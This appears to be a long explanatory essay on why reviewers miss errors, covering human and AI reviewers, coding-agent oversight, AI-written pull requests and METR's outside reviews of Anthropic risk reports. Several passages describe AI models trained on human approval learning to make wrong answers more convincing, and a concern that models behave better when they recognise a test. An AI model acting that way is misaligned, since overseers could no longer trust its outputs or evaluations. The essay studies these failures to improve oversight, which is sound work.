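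Lijo has no data on people to test these predictions about them. The model also assumes that anyone who keeps looking will eventually find the error, which isn't true if the checker can't recognise it.

In Lijo's experiment, an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, checked short financial briefs against company filings. It could look up each of nine figures, and Lijo told it to count a lookup as three minutes lost and a missed error as ten hours lost. In one test, 30% of the briefs contained a wrong figure. When Lijo told the reviewer the true rate, it let no wrong figures through. When he told it the rate was 3%, it looked up nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. A warning to treat the stated rate as unverified made little difference. In 26 of 40 reviews, the reviewer called the rate unverified but still looked up nothing.

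The AI reviewer mostly followed the arithmetic in its instructions. Nine lookups take 27 minutes, while skipping them at a 3% error rate would lose an expected 18 minutes. In a related test with accurate rates, it nearly always looked up all nine figures or none, whereas the model predicts a gradual reduction. The experiment shows that giving an AI reviewer a false error rate can make it stop checking, but it isn't evidence of how people behave.

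### Why reviewers don't notice their misses

A reviewer usually hears about her false alarms because someone follows them up, but hardly anyone follows up the items she passes. Her overall record can also look excellent when she misses most of the faults. Suppose ten items in 1,000 are faulty, and she finds three of them and raises no false alarms. She has judged 99.3% of the items correctly, but she would have been right about 99% if she had passed everything unread.

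A reviewer who has stopped checking also can't tell when the error rate rises. By the auditors' formula, she would have to check 352 drafts properly and find no errors to be 95% confident that the rate was below Lijo's threshold of 0.85%.

Auditors who reviewed working papers were similarly overconfident about mechanical and conceptual errors. Their overconfidence matters more because audit firms had begun giving more of the reviewing to junior staff and seniors, according to *Auditor Calibration in the Review Process*.

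Grossman and Cormack cite a study of document searches in which people found far less than they believed. For that study, *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System*, Blair and Maron (1985) worked with the two main defence lawyers in a large corporate lawsuit involving about 40,000 documents, or 350,000 pages. The lawyers said they needed at least 75% of the relevant documents on each question. Two assistants ran keyword searches, and the lawyers kept asking for more until they stated in writing that they were satisfied.

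Blair and Maron then took random samples from parts of the collection that the searches had not retrieved, and had the lawyers judge their relevance without knowing where the documents came from. Across 40 questions, the searches had found an average of 20% of the relevant documents. This is an upper estimate, because the samples came only from the parts most likely to contain more relevant documents.

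The lawyers had reason to feel confident, since 79% of the documents they received were relevant, but they couldn't see the documents that the searches didn't return. One set of searches looked for the word "accident", while people who might be to blame had written about an "unfortunate situation" or a "difficulty". The minutes of one meeting didn't mention the accident because everyone there knew why they were meeting.

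The lawyers missed relevant documents because their searches didn't find them. They recognised relevant documents very consistently once they saw them. For most of their questions, fewer than 2% of the documents were relevant. A reviewer with a very large evidence file often has to search it too, and finding plenty of good material is weak evidence of how much is left.

Reading more can also raise confidence without improving judgment. In an experiment in the early 1970s, the psychologist Paul Slovic asked eight experienced horse-race handicappers to predict the results of past races using 5, 10, 20 and then 40 pieces of information. Their confidence rose as they received more, but on average their accuracy did not. Forecasting a race is different from looking for errors, but the result is a reason not to take a reviewer's confidence after a long read as evidence that she has found the problems.

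### Planting faults to keep reviewers alert

If people miss faults because they have stopped expecting them, an institution can make faults more common by planting some. Airports in many countries do this. Their software inserts a fake weapon into the X-ray image of a real bag, and if the screener reports it, the screener immediately sees a message that it was a test. According to Becker and colleagues, detection was higher in airports that had adopted the system than in those that had not. However, the airports may have differed in other ways, and the performance data are classified.

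Becker and colleagues tested planted targets with students looking for a letter that appeared in 10% of images. Adding 50 images with planted targets to 250 ordinary ones improved detection in the ordinary images. Telling students afterwards where the planted target had been wasn't essential, but it seemed to help.

The benefit depended on what the researchers planted. In another experiment, students looked for both a T and an O. When every planted target was the same letter, students became better at finding that letter but not the other. Eye tracking in a later experiment may explain this result, as planted targets drew people's eyes towards similar shapes but did not lead them to examine more of the image overall.

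A large file can contain dozens of kinds of fault, each very rare. Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a baggage-screening game with 78 forbidden items. Players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Planting only arithmetic mistakes may therefore not help reviewers detect a biased test. An institution would have to plant many kinds of fault, including omissions like those Litvak created by deleting sentences.

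*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that of seven remedies Wolfe and colleagues tried in 2007, only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and they also increased false alarms. Becker and colleagues saw no such increase, but false alarms were so rare in their tasks that a change would have been hard to detect. In breast screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planting test cases did not improve detection over having two people screen each case.

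Planting enough faults to change what reviewers expect would also take a lot of work. Raising the prevalence from 1% to 10% in a set of 1,000 reports would require 100 extra faulty reports. Someone would have to make them convincing and then remove them all before anyone relied on the set. Planting a few errors would take less work and could show whether a reviewer had stopped looking, but it would measure her detection rate only roughly. If she found all ten planted errors, that would rule out only detection rates below about 74%, with 95% confidence.

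### From pictures to documents

None of these prevalence experiments had people read an evidence file. Misses caused by pressing a key too quickly should mostly disappear when people read slowly and write down their findings. Mind wandering could be worse over several hours of reading than over a few seconds with an image. Reviewers also have less indication of when their search of a document is complete, because there is nearly always one more figure to compare or source to look for.

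The higher threshold is the part most likely to carry over, because it depends on what people expect rather than on what they are looking at. Journal reviewers find fewer errors when a paper reports a positive result, and the people who accepted the Nimrod's safety case assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe.

An audit firm could measure the effect in its own work by copying the method of Evans and colleagues. Over several months, it could slip working papers with known errors into its managers' normal reviewing. Other managers would later review the same papers in a batch where half were faulty. If the second group found many more of the errors, low prevalence would probably explain the difference, provided that group also believed it was doing ordinary work.

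## Whether review changes when an AI wrote the work

Much of the code and writing that people now review comes from AI models. On one view, this only gives reviewers more to read and less time for each page, so what is known about reading load and rare errors still applies. On another view, AI writing also removes the cues that reviewers use to decide where to look. Someone who misunderstands a subject often writes about it clumsily, and a programmer who is new to a program is more likely to break it. AI-written text usually reads smoothly whether it is right or wrong, and there may be no author whose record the reviewer can check.

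Losing such cues could greatly reduce the share of faults a reviewer finds. Suppose she receives 100 code changes, ten of them faulty, and has time to check 30 properly, finding 60% of the faults in those. If she uses clumsy writing and authors' inexperience to choose 30 changes that contain seven of the faults, she finds 42% of all the faults. Without those cues, her 30 changes would contain about three faults, and she would find 18%. If she kept the cues but received twice as many changes, she would find 21%, so the two problems could look the same in her records. Doubling her reviewing time would make up for the extra volume, but making up for the lost cues would take more than double the time, because she would have to check 70 of the 100 changes.

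### Overseeing a coding agent

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, watched 36 people oversee an AI agent that wrote short Python programs for them. Each person completed six tasks, in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent's code was correct in one task, had a blatant defect in another, and had a silent defect in the third. The blatant defect made the automatic checks fail and came with a comment explaining the problem. The silent defect broke one of the written requirements, but the code still passed the checks.

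Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. The code had to pass automatic checks before they could submit it, but they were warned in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functionality. After the first round, they saw how their three solutions had done.

People readily noticed the blatant defects but found and fixed only 28 of the 71 silent ones (39%). The share they fixed rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second. It varied from 8% to 75% between tasks, so the average depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose. Advanced programmers fixed 57% and beginners 17%, though there were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners.

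Participants' confidence barely indicated whether they had succeeded. In 34 of the 43 cases where a silent defect remained (79%), they rated their confidence that the solution met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. In the first round, average confidence was 4.30 when they had fixed the defect and 4.12 when they had not. Seeing their first-round results did not noticeably improve their calibration.

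In 65 of the 71 tasks with a silent defect, these participants did some checking beyond what the experiment required.

| What participants did | Tasks with a silent defect |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required checks | 6 |
| Added only generic checks | 23 |
| Tested a specific risk, but not the one that mattered | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |
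| Fixed the defect | 28 |

A generic check meant running the supplied example again, or asking the agent to check its code without saying what to look for. In one task, the program had to add up a customer's charges and subtract refunds, but the agent's code ignored refunds. The code still gave the right answer on the supplied example, however often people ran it. A test with a cancelled charge would not have exposed the error either. A test with a charge and an equal refund would have, because the code would have returned the full charge instead of zero. A check that gives the same result for correct and faulty code doesn't show that the code is correct, but passing one can still make people feel more certain.

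Participants improved in the second round because they did better checks, not more of them. About 92% did some extra checking in the first round and 91% in the second, but the share who tested a relevant risk and recognised the defect rose from 31% to 54%. Participants spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't, but some of the extra time went on the repair, so the difference doesn't show that slower checking would have helped on the other tasks.

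A visible failure may make people more careful for a short while. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a blatant one, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, and overall, people fixed silent defects at about the same rate before a blatant defect (39%) as after one (40%). If the effect is real, an institution that plants errors to keep reviewers alert would have to plant them often.

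The experiment included no human-written code, so it can't show that people missed these defects because an AI had written the code. The 39% detection rate is within the range for Baum's participants on human-written changes, though the tasks were too different for a close comparison.

### AI-written pull requests

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) compares pull requests by AI and human authors in GitHub projects that had received both. Some of the percentages below are calculated from the paper's counts.

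| | AI-written | Human-written |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 9,616 | 5,574 |
| With any recorded review | 71% | 65% |
| With a person taking part in the review | 30% | 31% |
| Reviewed only by people | 6% | 17% |
| Human comments classed as review | 66% | 94% |
| Human comments classed as instructions to an AI agent | 26% | 2% |

People were about as likely to take part in reviewing AI-written pull requests as human-written ones, but a smaller share of what they wrote on the AI-written ones was evaluation. The counts imply that pull requests in which a person took part received an average of 1.4 review comments if AI-written and 2.4 if human-written.

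That gap partly reflects how the researchers sorted the comments. A reviewer who finds a fault in a colleague's code describes it, which counts as review. If an AI agent wrote the code, she may tell the agent to fix the fault, which counts as an instruction even though she had to evaluate the code to give it. If all such instructions counted as review, the averages would be 2.0 and 2.4. The review category is also broad enough to include "thanks" and "lgtm" ("looks good to me").

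The choice of projects also matters. Within projects that receive both AI-written and human-written pull requests, people took part in reviewing the two kinds at similar rates. Across all the popular projects with AI-written pull requests, people took part in reviewing only 16% of them, compared with 31% of human-written ones, but this gap is not good evidence that people neglect AI-written code. Duma and colleagues did not adjust for the size or difficulty of the changes, though, and they could not count people who approved a change without commenting.

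A different measure suggests the opposite. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations by Zhong and colleagues, which found that people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-written code. The extra rounds could mean closer scrutiny or code that needed more repairs.

Some of the code labeled human-written in these comparisons probably came from AI. *AgenTag* (2026) found explicit signs of AI authorship in at least 5% of the pull requests that its dataset listed as human. Duma and colleagues removed 1,044 such cases from their own sample but could not detect AI use that left no trace. Any AI-written code that remained in the human group would make the two groups look more alike than they are.

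The size of an AI-written change explains much of the work of reviewing it. In *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests*, Dao, Pham and colleagues (2026) analysed 33,707 pull requests by AI agents and found that larger changes received more reviews and comments (a correlation of about 0.6). A model that used features such as size and file types could identify in advance most of the pull requests that needed a lot of review, while a model based on the descriptions did little better than chance. The study had no human-written changes for comparison, and longer human-written changes may well take more work too, so it doesn't show whether AI authorship itself adds to the work.

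Projects accepted 28% of these AI-written changes within a minute. The median size was 68 changed lines, which would take about eight minutes to read at SmartBear's recommended maximum of 500 lines an hour. Someone may have read the code before submitting it, but in most of these cases nobody can have reviewed it properly afterwards.

### What reviewers ask for

Rahman and colleagues also surveyed 239 software practitioners in 31 countries about what makes an AI-written change worth reviewing. Before starting a review, 67% wanted the change to pass automatic tests, 57% wanted a clear description of its purpose, and 42% wanted evidence that a known person would maintain the code. Only 19% applied the same criteria regardless of who wrote the change.

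The most common reasons for putting off a review were a vague AI-generated description (65%), a very large change the author had not broken down (51%) and missing tests for changed behaviour (51%). Most of these faults would also make human-written code hard to review. They may simply be more common now that code takes so little effort to produce. In the same survey, 78% said they had more pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common.

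*Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) reports other answers from the same survey that do concern authorship. Among respondents, 65% said they initially trusted AI-written code less than human-written code. 44% said they would block an AI-written change if they couldn't settle a doubt in time, compared with 19% for a human-written one. Before approving AI-written code, 55% said they relied on working through the critical cases themselves, compared with 29% for human-written code. The successful participants in the coding-agent experiment did something similar when they tested a specific requirement.

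Respondents distrusted AI-written changes most where tests reveal least. When a change has passed its tests and is described as reorganising code without altering what it does, 52% would probably accept it without further explanation if a human wrote it, but only 20% would if an AI did. For simple cleanup, the figures were 86% and 74%. The true gaps are probably smaller, because the question about AI always came second and mentioned extra human explanation.

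People's survey answers may also differ from their behavior. In *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (Singh, Sovrano and colleagues, 2026), 385 developers decided whether to accept proposed code revisions labeled as human or AI. According to the summary by Rahman and colleagues, the label had no statistically reliable effect on their decisions, but greater complexity made them accept more incorrect revisions.

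Earlier experiments did find that people review code differently when told that a machine wrote it. In a 2020 study, 37 students were slightly less likely to accept code labelled as machine-written. Tang and colleagues (2024) found that 28 participants checked AI-written code more, and repaired it better, when they knew an AI had written it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) notes that these participants could not reliably recognise such code for themselves. Software can do this fairly well. In the *AgenTag* tests, a program using only the text of pull requests scored 0.85 out of 1 at telling AI authors from human ones.

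Labeling changes as AI-written could therefore restore some of what reviewers lose, and software could add the label where authors don't. But the label applies to the whole change, so a reviewer can't use it to find which of 300 lines is wrong. If most changes in her queue are AI-written, she also can't use it to decide which to read first.

### Training on human approval

AI errors might also be harder to catch because developers train language models partly on human ratings, and a model can earn a high rating by being right or seeming right. This kind of training is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues (2024) tested this by having people judge a model's answers from before and after this training, with three to ten minutes for each answer.

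The training made the answers more convincing but no more accurate. The share of wrong answers that people accepted as correct rose by 24 percentage points for questions about a long passage and by 18 points for programming problems. Some of the wrong programs passed every test the participants had written for them.

This is evidence about AI-written work itself, because the volume and time limits stayed the same. But Wen and colleagues compared two versions of an AI model, rather than an AI model with a human author, and people can learn to write persuasively too. The models were also far weaker than current models, so the numbers may not apply to those. In the October 2026 debate experiments, judges were about as accurate after advice from a single copy of Claude Opus 4.5 as before it, so there is no sign that the newer model's arguments misled them on average. But these experiments did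 not compare the model before and after training on human approval, so they can't show whether such training still makes errors harder to catch.

### When the answer key is wrong

A reviewer can also reject correct AI-written work. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished research calculations, along with their answers, from physicists. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 49 right when it could search the web and run code.

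Chandra and colleagues had at first marked several more of the AI's answers wrong. When they consulted the physicists who had supplied the problems, they found subtle errors in the physicists' solutions. In each of these cases, the corrected solution matched the AI's answer.

Mistakes like these matter more as AI models improve. Suppose three of the 50 answers in a key are wrong. If a model gets 15 other problems wrong, its answers differ from the key 18 times, and three of those differences come from errors in the key. If the model gets only one other problem wrong, there are four differences, and three still come from errors in the key. A grader who trusts the key would then count four mistakes instead of one, and put the model's accuracy at 92% instead of 98%.

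Rechecking only the disagreements creates a smaller bias in the model's favour. A recheck can change an answer's mark from wrong to right, but nobody rechecks an answer when the key and the model have the same mistake. A shared mistake is unlikely when the answer is a long number, though both answers could come from the same error in a published paper. Rechecking a random sample of the agreements as well would show how often this happens.

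The physics problems also give some support to the view that AI errors are becoming less obvious. The weaker models made some mistakes that would have been obvious to an expert, such as using formulas for five dimensions in a four-dimensional problem. Anthropic's Opus 5.5, which solved 46 of the 50 problems with web search, made subtler errors. In one, it used starting values from a related paper instead of those in the question. But the experts' own errors were subtle too, so any capable author may make errors that are hard to spot.

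### Separating authorship from volume

The experiment by Singh and colleagues isolates the effect of what reviewers believe about the author, and gives little reason to think that this belief alone changes their decisions. Wen's result isolates a property of the AI-written answers. Duma and colleagues compared work by authorship, but differences in the size of the changes could explain what they found. The link between size and review effort and the growing queues in the survey both concern volume. Reviewers clearly have more to read, but the evidence that they find a smaller share of the errors in AI-written work than in comparable human-written work is still weak.

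One experiment could separate these explanations. Researchers would give the same programming tasks to people and AI agents, choose solutions of similar length, and have several experts test each one thoroughly to find naturally occurring errors. They would then randomly assign each reviewer solutions written by AI or by people, a label describing them as AI-written or human-written, and either five or twenty solutions to review in two hours.

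Comparing the same solutions under different labels would show the effect of believing that an AI wrote them. Comparing AI-written and human-written solutions under the same label would show whether the work itself is harder to check. Giving some reviewers five solutions and others twenty would show the effect of volume. If lost cues are the problem, the gap between AI-written and human-written work should be widest among reviewers with twenty solutions, because they have to choose where to look. Planting identical errors in some solutions of both kinds would show whether AI-written work is harder to check because it reads more smoothly or because it contains different kinds of errors.

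If the detection rate fell from 40% to 30%, the researchers would need to give reviewers about 700 opportunities to find an error, split evenly between the two conditions, to have an 80% chance of picking up the difference. The same reviews could be used for all three comparisons. Testing whether a heavier load widens the gap between AI-written and human-written work by ten points would take about four times as many opportunities. Both numbers would have to be higher in practice, because a reviewer who misses one error is more likely to miss the next.

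## What outside reviewers found in AI companies' risk reports

People who review evidence about AI systems get most of it from the company under review. When a developer releases a new model, it usually publishes a system card reporting its tests of the model. Some developers also publish risk reports, in which they present evidence and arguments about how dangerous their AI systems are.

The risk reports are long, but one person can read them. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) gives the length of Anthropic's second risk report as 186 pages, which would take about seven and a half hours to read at the earlier example's rate of 25 pages an hour. The evidence behind the report is harder to review because much of it is internal data, staff surveys and results from unreleased models.

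METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests advanced AI models, has published several reviews of Anthropic's reports. No one seems to have published a measurement of the share of errors that such reviewers find. METR's reviews list the problems it noticed, but readers can't tell from them how many it missed.

### What reviewers receive

METR has worked from very different sets of evidence. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) concerned the risk that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 would act on their own in ways that lead to a catastrophe. For that review, Anthropic supplied drafts with and without its redactions, and other material.

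METR's (2026) evidence about Claude Mythos 5.1 was mostly Anthropic's own summary of what the model could do. METR received scores on 212 benchmarks (standard tests), answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. It could also use the model for ten working days with the model's reasoning visible, which gave it some of its own transcripts (full records of what a model did and said during a test). But METR ran only a few tests, so it had to trust most of the 212 scores.

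Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had only the internal version of the August report when writing *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, and they describe their review as relatively lightweight. A reviewer who has only the report can check whether its conclusions follow from its stated facts, but not whether those facts are correct.

### A survey of 16 people

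METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* gives an unusually full account of how one of these reviews went. Anthropic had argued in its February 2026 report that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. The argument went roughly as follows:

1. Opus 4.6 can't do the job of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, and isn't close to it.
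2. It therefore can't fully automate AI research.
3. AI research is a good early indicator for other kinds of dangerous research.
4. The risk from automated research in any field is therefore very low.

If the first step is wrong, the report's conclusion fails. Anthropic could no longer support that step with its tests of how well a model works without help, because Opus 4.6 did too well on most of them. Anthropic instead relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

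The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. Anthropic reported that none of the survey participants believed the model met the threshold. METR obtained the survey questions and a summary of how Anthropic followed up on the answers, and found several problems.

The lowest answer the 16 employees could give was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. They would all have ticked that box whether they thought the chance was 40% or 0.1%, and a 40% chance would hardly support a conclusion that the risk is very low.

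Five of the 16 had also given a different answer at first. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had either been thinking of a different or easier threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It didn't follow up in the same way with those whose answers implied a low risk, so a misunderstanding in the other direction would have gone uncorrected.

One of the five never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different", but its summary counted the missing answer as a no.

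| | Below 50% | Another answer | No direct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answers | 11 | 5 | – |
| After Anthropic's follow-up | 15 | 0 | 1 |
| As Anthropic summarised the result | 16 | 0 | 0 |

METR had smaller objections to the wording. The questionnaire opened with a statement that Anthropic would use it to decide whether the model needed a stricter safety level. A heading above the main question referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". Both could have nudged employees towards answers that made the model look less capable. METR also doubted that employees could judge the matter well, because people's answers to similar surveys in its earlier research were poorly calibrated.

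METR rated the small sample a minor issue and the answer options a significant one. That seems right, because even if a thousand employees had ticked "below 50%", their answers would not show whether they thought the chance was 1% or 40%. The question had the same weakness as the generic checks in the coding-agent experiment, which gave the same result whether the code was right or wrong.

Reading the risk report more slowly would not have revealed most of this. The Opus 4.6 system card disclosed that five people had first answered differently, and the missing answer emerged only in correspondence. METR needed to work out which claim the conclusion depended on, find the evidence for it and ask Anthropic how it had collected that evidence. The decisive material was one small table and a short questionnaire, so an extra week on the rest of the report might have added very little.

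### Accepting a conclusion but not the evidence for it

METR rated five of the report's main claims on how strong the reasoning was, how adequate the information was, and whether METR agreed. These are the ratings from its updated review, with the claims shortened.

| Claim | Reasoning | Information | METR's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 can't fully automate research in key fields and isn't very close to it | Significant issues | Sufficient | Agree |
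| This is enough to consider the risk low for now | Significant issues | – | Uncertain |
| The risk of a catastrophe from automated research by Opus 4.6 or a weaker Anthropic model is very low | Significant issues | Sufficient | Agree |
| The same would be true if every developer had similar models and practices | Sufficient | – | Agree |
| If Anthropic becomes less confident about the model's limits, its reports must become more comprehensive | Sufficient | – | Agree |

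METR had reservations that don't appear in the last column, where the report seems to pass easily. It was uncertain about the step from the first claim to the third, because AI could speed up research dramatically without automating all of it. For example, progress could be much faster if AI systems did the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people still chose the direction. METR also wanted an explicit argument that AI research would be automated before other dangerous fields.

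METR agreed that the risk was very low, but mainly because of evidence from outside the report. METR's own tests suggested that Opus 4.6 was not capable enough, and nobody had credibly reported the model automating a dangerous field of research during months of public use. Anthropic had also sent examples of the model's mistakes and data on how its staff used it, which helped but was not decisive. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only the evidence in the original report.

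METR reached a similar verdict on a separate Anthropic report about sabotage by Opus 4.6. It agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible", but considered several supporting claims weak. METR worried most that the model might behave better when it recognised a test, which would make Anthropic's tests less sensitive. It also pointed to some mild misbehaviour that those tests had missed. METR was again more confident because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

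An uneventful record is evidence of safety, but it exists only after a model's release, so it can't help anyone decide whether to release that model. It is also weak evidence about the next, more capable model. A long record without disaster had made people so sure that the Nimrod was safe.

The review of the automated-research section took just over seven weeks. METR received the unpublished material on 6 March 2026, sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on 25 March and a draft on 14 April, and delivered its final versions on 27 April. By then, Anthropic had a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, which neither the report nor the review covered.

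METR wrote two final versions of its review because it expected Anthropic to correct some of the problems. The updated version leaves out the miscounted answer, and METR advises readers to use the original. Anyone counting errors in such reports would miss this one if they read only the corrected report and the updated review. METR also recommended that future surveys offer an answer such as "less than 1%", use neutral wording and include more people.

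Reviewers also can't catch errors in sections they don't review. METR did not review the February report's two sections on chemical and biological weapons. In August, Anthropic disclosed that a gap in one of its classifiers, programs that screen for dangerous uses of a model, had gone unnoticed for eleven months. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the company then retroactively gave one of its chemical and biological risks a worse rating. An outside reviewer might not have found the gap either, since finding it could have required testing the classifier itself.

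### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

The most thorough review so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), in which METR tried to estimate how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked on the review from 12 August to 29 October. That is roughly 1,100 hours, while journal reviewers spend about two hours on a manuscript. METR interviewed Anthropic staff about fifteen times and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use.

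METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The main measurement was an index combining many benchmark scores, which rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95% range 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

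Even with all that time and access, the reviewers could not reach a precise answer, because the evidence was open to several interpretations. But they did see evidence that a reader of published documents would not have had. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who looked only at released models could argue that progress had jumped once, with no lasting change in its rate. The scores of unreleased models made that much harder to argue.

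METR also treated employees' own estimates of how much AI sped them up as very loose evidence. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in informal polls on the company's messaging system, staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work. A researcher who can set up an experiment in an afternoon may still have to wait for the results, and the experiment may fail.

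Mowshowitz writes that METR's team had not expected to find substantial acceleration. That makes it less likely that they just saw what they expected, as reviewers sometimes do when a paper reports a positive result. But METR used Anthropic's AI models for much of its data analysis, so it relied partly on a product of the company it was reviewing.

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Anthropic had already said in the public version of its August report that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the private version was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate was just under two, and it thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

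Using the private version, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

The public wording may have been literally true, since 1.97 is less than two, but it suggested a margin that the evidence didn't support. A careful reader would have seen nothing wrong with the sentence, because the fault was a missing qualification. Litvak's AI reviewers had the same difficulty when he deleted a sentence from papers. METR could see the problem because it had both versions.

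The difference mattered because Anthropic's safety policy includes an early warning threshold for this kind of acceleration. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic announced in a securities filing on 10 November that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, though it based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress.

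METR published its review sixteen weeks after 15 July. If Anthropic really was progressing at twice its earlier rate, its models improved as much in that time as they previously would have in about 32 weeks. An accurate review can still arrive too late to influence the decisions it concerns.

### What the public can't see

METR could publish its main conclusions from the November assessment, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The table compares that assessment with three other METR reviews.

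| Review | Main evidence | Anthropic's control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| February report, automated research | The report, an unpublished supplement and correspondence | Could veto or redact; redacted nothing |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 212 benchmark scores, a questionnaire, one interview and a few tests by METR | Could edit the summary |
| August report, misalignment | The internal version of the report | Could veto or redact; redacted nothing |
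| November assessment | Internal data and about fifteen interviews | Could redact; removed most of the key evidence |

The reviews without redactions were not necessarily more open, because a company has little to redact if it shares little confidential material with reviewers. The heaviest redactions came where METR had seen the most. Readers therefore need to know what the reviewers saw to interpret a lack of redactions.

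Anthropic told METR that it had removed confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company gives broader reasons for withholding evidence: some of it could help malicious actors, and some is commercially sensitive. It sees deep access for outside evaluators as the alternative to full publication. According to Brinsa, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

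The concern about helping competitors is reasonable. If the redacted pages explain how to speed up AI research, publishing them could increase the risk METR was assessing. But Anthropic also has a commercial interest in secrecy, and it alone decided what to remove. METR could list the kinds of evidence it was unable to describe, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks, but readers can't judge whether each redaction was necessary.

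Redaction also prevents other people from finding METR's mistakes. Bot Mutiny reports that METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI but called this estimate very uncertain. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that the share is below half. He reasons that as AI makes researchers more productive, a company has good reason to buy more computing power for their experiments, which accounts for some of the speed-up. He had to argue from a general model of research progress because only METR and Anthropic can use the redacted evidence, which might help settle the disagreement.

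Six weeks before the assessment, Cotra (2026) argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible. Cotra, who works at METR, wants outside scientists to be able to form their own view instead of trusting the evaluator's. Publication would also make it easier to tell good evaluators from lenient ones. She accepts that some redaction is unavoidable. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress should see the full report, which would let a second group examine the evidence without giving it to competitors.

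An evaluator that depends on a company for access may also hesitate to criticise it. METR acknowledged that objecting to redactions could affect its future access. It took no payment from Anthropic and disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from the company. A colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. Partway through the assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable, before METR had reached a conclusion on it.

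### Who will review next

Outside review has so far been largely voluntary. Four companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) took part in the pilot behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which examined the risk from AI agents that developers use internally. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's board, can request an outside review of a risk report. Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Trust had not done so for the August report.

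Outside review is becoming more regular. In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026, AI companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Reuters reported in December 2026 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December (*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the auditors may start work before they know which standards to apply.

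Anthropic has begun giving a team from METR access similar to an employee's. It is also working with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and is in early discussions with others. Anthropic wants evaluators to understand how tests of AI models can go wrong and to hold no shares in the company they evaluate.

OpenAI (November 2026) explains in *Managing frontier AI risk* that it now prepares safety cases for its models and requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and again before release. Reviews at those points could influence the decision, unlike one that arrives months after release. But the reviewers would not have months of uneventful public use to consider, which helped persuade METR about Opus 4.6.

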